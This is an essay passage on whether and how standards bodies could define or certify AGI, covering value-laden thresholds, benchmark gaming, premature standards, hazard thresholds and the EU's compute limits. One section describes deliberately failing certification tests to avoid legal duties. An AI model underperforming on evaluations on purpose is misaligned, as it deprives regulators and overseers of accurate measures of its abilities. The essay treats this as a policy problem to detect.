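Some critics think no committee should define AGI, however open its process. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. When we call someone healthy, for example, we describe their body and also judge that its condition is good. Calling a machine intelligent similarly involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having.

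This judgement affects choices that look purely technical. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels, although such tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones on the face of it. Other examples that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give include requiring one system to be good at everything, when people have very different strengths, and testing systems alone, when people solve many problems in groups. (They also question whether one set of levels can be the best tool for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.)

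A committee may not avoid the problem by presenting its threshold as a neutral convention. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that conventions have effects of their own. Once organisations arrange their work and money around a measure, they start to take it for granted and it becomes harder to change. These researchers cite the argument, from research on SAE's driving levels, that these apparently descriptive categories promoted a single vision of transport, in which the future is automated.

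The best answer to this critique is that standards bodies make value judgements all the time and often say so. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a tolerable risk as one that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The definition comes from an ISO and IEC guide for committees dealing with safety, and the revised guide (ISO/IEC, 2014) added provisions on vulnerable consumers. Slides from SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society, describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency varies its target for each person's risk from a cancer-causing chemical, taking into account how many people the chemical reaches. Regulators need such a target even though no experiment can determine the right one.

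Openness may not be enough, though. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of one summary for policymakers. Publishing the reasons for each choice did little for people who lacked the expertise to judge what a different choice would have meant. The researchers want affected communities to help define future AI, for example through citizens' assemblies, while keeping a role for specialists.

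AGI also differs from safety in that people disagree about what to measure, which weakens the reply. Almost everyone agrees that a bicycle's brakes should prevent crashes, so a committee mainly has to decide how much risk to accept. A committee could still publish a defensible AGI threshold if it described the threshold as one choice among several and explained its purpose, but it could not defend using a certificate to claim that it had discovered what intelligence is.

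### Gaming a fixed target

Developers already compete for high scores on popular benchmarks. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers pursue these scores for reputation and money, even though the scores are poor predictors of how a model performs in real use. They write that even the ARC tests, which Chollet and colleagues promoted partly to encourage a wider range of research, became another score to chase in practice, with more media attention than most. Developers would have a stronger reason to chase a certificate with legal effects than a benchmark score.

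Preparing for the test isn't always harmful. A manufacturer that improves its brakes only to pass the brake test has still improved its brakes, and a developer that gives its model a working long-term memory only to earn a certificate has still built something useful. Preparation becomes a problem when it raises the score without raising the ability, so the strength of this objection depends on how easily the test allows that.

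New secret tasks make it harder to inflate a score but not to lower one, because a system can deliberately fail new tasks as easily as old ones. Suppose an AGI certificate would bring a company $50 million in extra sales but also legal duties costing $80 million. The company would be $30 million better off if its system failed. Another company with the same model and more customers might try hard to pass. If one threshold triggers both rewards and duties, a committee can't predict whether developers will try to raise or lower their scores. Separate thresholds for advertising and regulation would make the incentives clearer, and regulators could then concentrate on detecting deliberate failure.

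### Standardising too early

A threshold can also be premature even if nobody tries to game it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to standardise AI while mature, shared methods are still emerging, but argues that progress is possible and necessary because committees can specify risk management and reproducible technical checks even when models and data remain uncertain. This argument is convincing for a company's procedures, but less so for a human-level threshold, which depends on whether the test measures general ability. Repeating the test doesn't show whether it does.

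When a law depends on standards that are not ready, its rules can be delayed, as happened with the EU's AI Act. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists missing harmonised standards among the problems that led the EU to amend the Act. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, the European Commission wanted the rules for high-risk systems to start only after it confirmed that standards or other help with compliance were available, but the European Parliament opposed this. The adopted amendment set new dates instead. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

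Waiting is also risky, because a weak test can become the accepted one without any committee choosing it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) found a strong consensus among critics that benchmarks promote a particular view of what matters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how RealToxicityPrompts became an accepted standard for detecting hateful and toxic language despite its known biases. That benchmark also relies on an automated scoring service that is due to close. If standards bodies do nothing about AGI, the public may come to treat a benchmark as the definition just because it is popular.

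A committee could reduce both risks by first publishing the test method as a provisional document with an expiry date and no pass mark. Laboratories could then check whether they get the same results, and researchers could check whether those results predict anything outside the test. Contracts and laws would have no pass mark to refer to in the meantime, so mistakes would be easier to correct.

### A profile without a verdict

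A laboratory could also publish a system's results in each domain beside the human results, without certifying that the system passed a single threshold. A hospital could look at memory and reading, while a games company might care more about reaction speed. Researchers could compare profiles from year to year without arguing about which system was the first AGI. This approach fits the view of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who prefer many specific goals to a single goal called AGI.

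A profile avoids the problem of the pass mark, but readers still have to compare the system with the right people. Companies would also advertise their best domains, and journalists would probably add up the scores themselves. A laboratory could discourage this by requiring anyone who quoted one result to publish the whole profile.

Contracts and laws cannot rely on a profile alone. If a contract made payment due when the profile looked sufficiently human, the parties would probably end up disputing what that meant. They could instead make payment due once the system reached the median in three named domains. That would still be a threshold, but one suited to what they were buying.

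### Thresholds for particular hazards

Safety rules can use thresholds for specific dangers. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with new ones that could be far more destructive (CB-2).

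These thresholds avoid much of the dispute about intelligence, because people who disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent can still agree that it should not help anyone start an epidemic. OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI could make that decision without knowing whether Astra was AGI.

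Hazard thresholds can still be hard to apply. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. An outsider might have judged differently. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies itself, though it publishes risk reports and a record of changes, and aims for independent outside review. In the terms of ISO/IEC's conformity assessment standard, these are first-party declarations.

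Independent certifiers could fix that without any definition of AGI, but a hazard threshold would still catch only the dangers that somebody has thought of. A system that could do nearly everything people do might cause harms that no list includes, which is the best safety argument for keeping some general threshold as well.

### The EU's computing threshold

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This is about as vague as ISO/IEC's definition of AGI, but the EU has added thresholds based on how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, a developer uses to train a model. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, a model counts as general-purpose from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP unless it only does a specialised job such as weather forecasting.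 From 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its developer then has extra duties, including risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting, but can argue that the model is an exception.

A common rule of thumb for estimating training computation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU's line for systemic risk. Doubling the text would put the model above it.

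A developer can make this calculation before training starts, with no human sample or panel of judges. It also can't lower the number by having the model answer questions badly. But the number is a poor measure of what the model can do. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that a more efficient developer could build a more dangerous model with less computation. Outsiders also often have to rely on estimates, because companies do not publish exact figures for their proprietary models.

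The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Austria's regulator estimated that Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train the largest Llama 3 model, which puts it above the EU's threshold. The same model would fall below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's SB 53, which sets duties for developers of frontier models. Neither threshold marks human-level ability. Computing power is a reasonable way to decide which models regulators should examine first, provided they can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

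### Which purposes still need a general threshold

| Purpose | Most suitable basis | Need for a general human-level threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a system to buy | A profile and a trial on the buyer's own work | None |
| Tracking progress in AI | A profile, repeated over time | None |
| Deciding which models to examine first | Computing power used in training | None |
| Controlling a known danger | A threshold for that hazard | None |
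| Ending a payment or licence | A date or a cap | None, unless the parties want it to depend on AGI |
| Releasing money for retraining | Data on jobs and wages | Little |
| Applying a contract or law that refers to AGI | An agreed definition and test | Strong |
| Checking an advertisement for "human-level AI" | A certificate for a stated threshold | Strong |
| Preparing for dangers that nobody has listed | A general threshold with a low bar for action | Some |

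A certified threshold is most needed when someone has already used the term "human-level". If a company advertises a human-level system, for example, a consumer protection agency needs to know what buyers were entitled to expect. A certificate would give the agency something to check, and the agency could ask a company without one to describe its product more specifically. A government that is still drafting a law can usually do without a threshold by naming the ability or effect it cares about.

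Preparing for unlisted dangers requires a different threshold from advertising. The specimen clause requires 97.5% confidence, which suits an advertiser, but a safety regulator would want to act on weaker evidence, and probably before a system reached human level in every domain. Advertisers and regulators could use the same test results with different pass marks.
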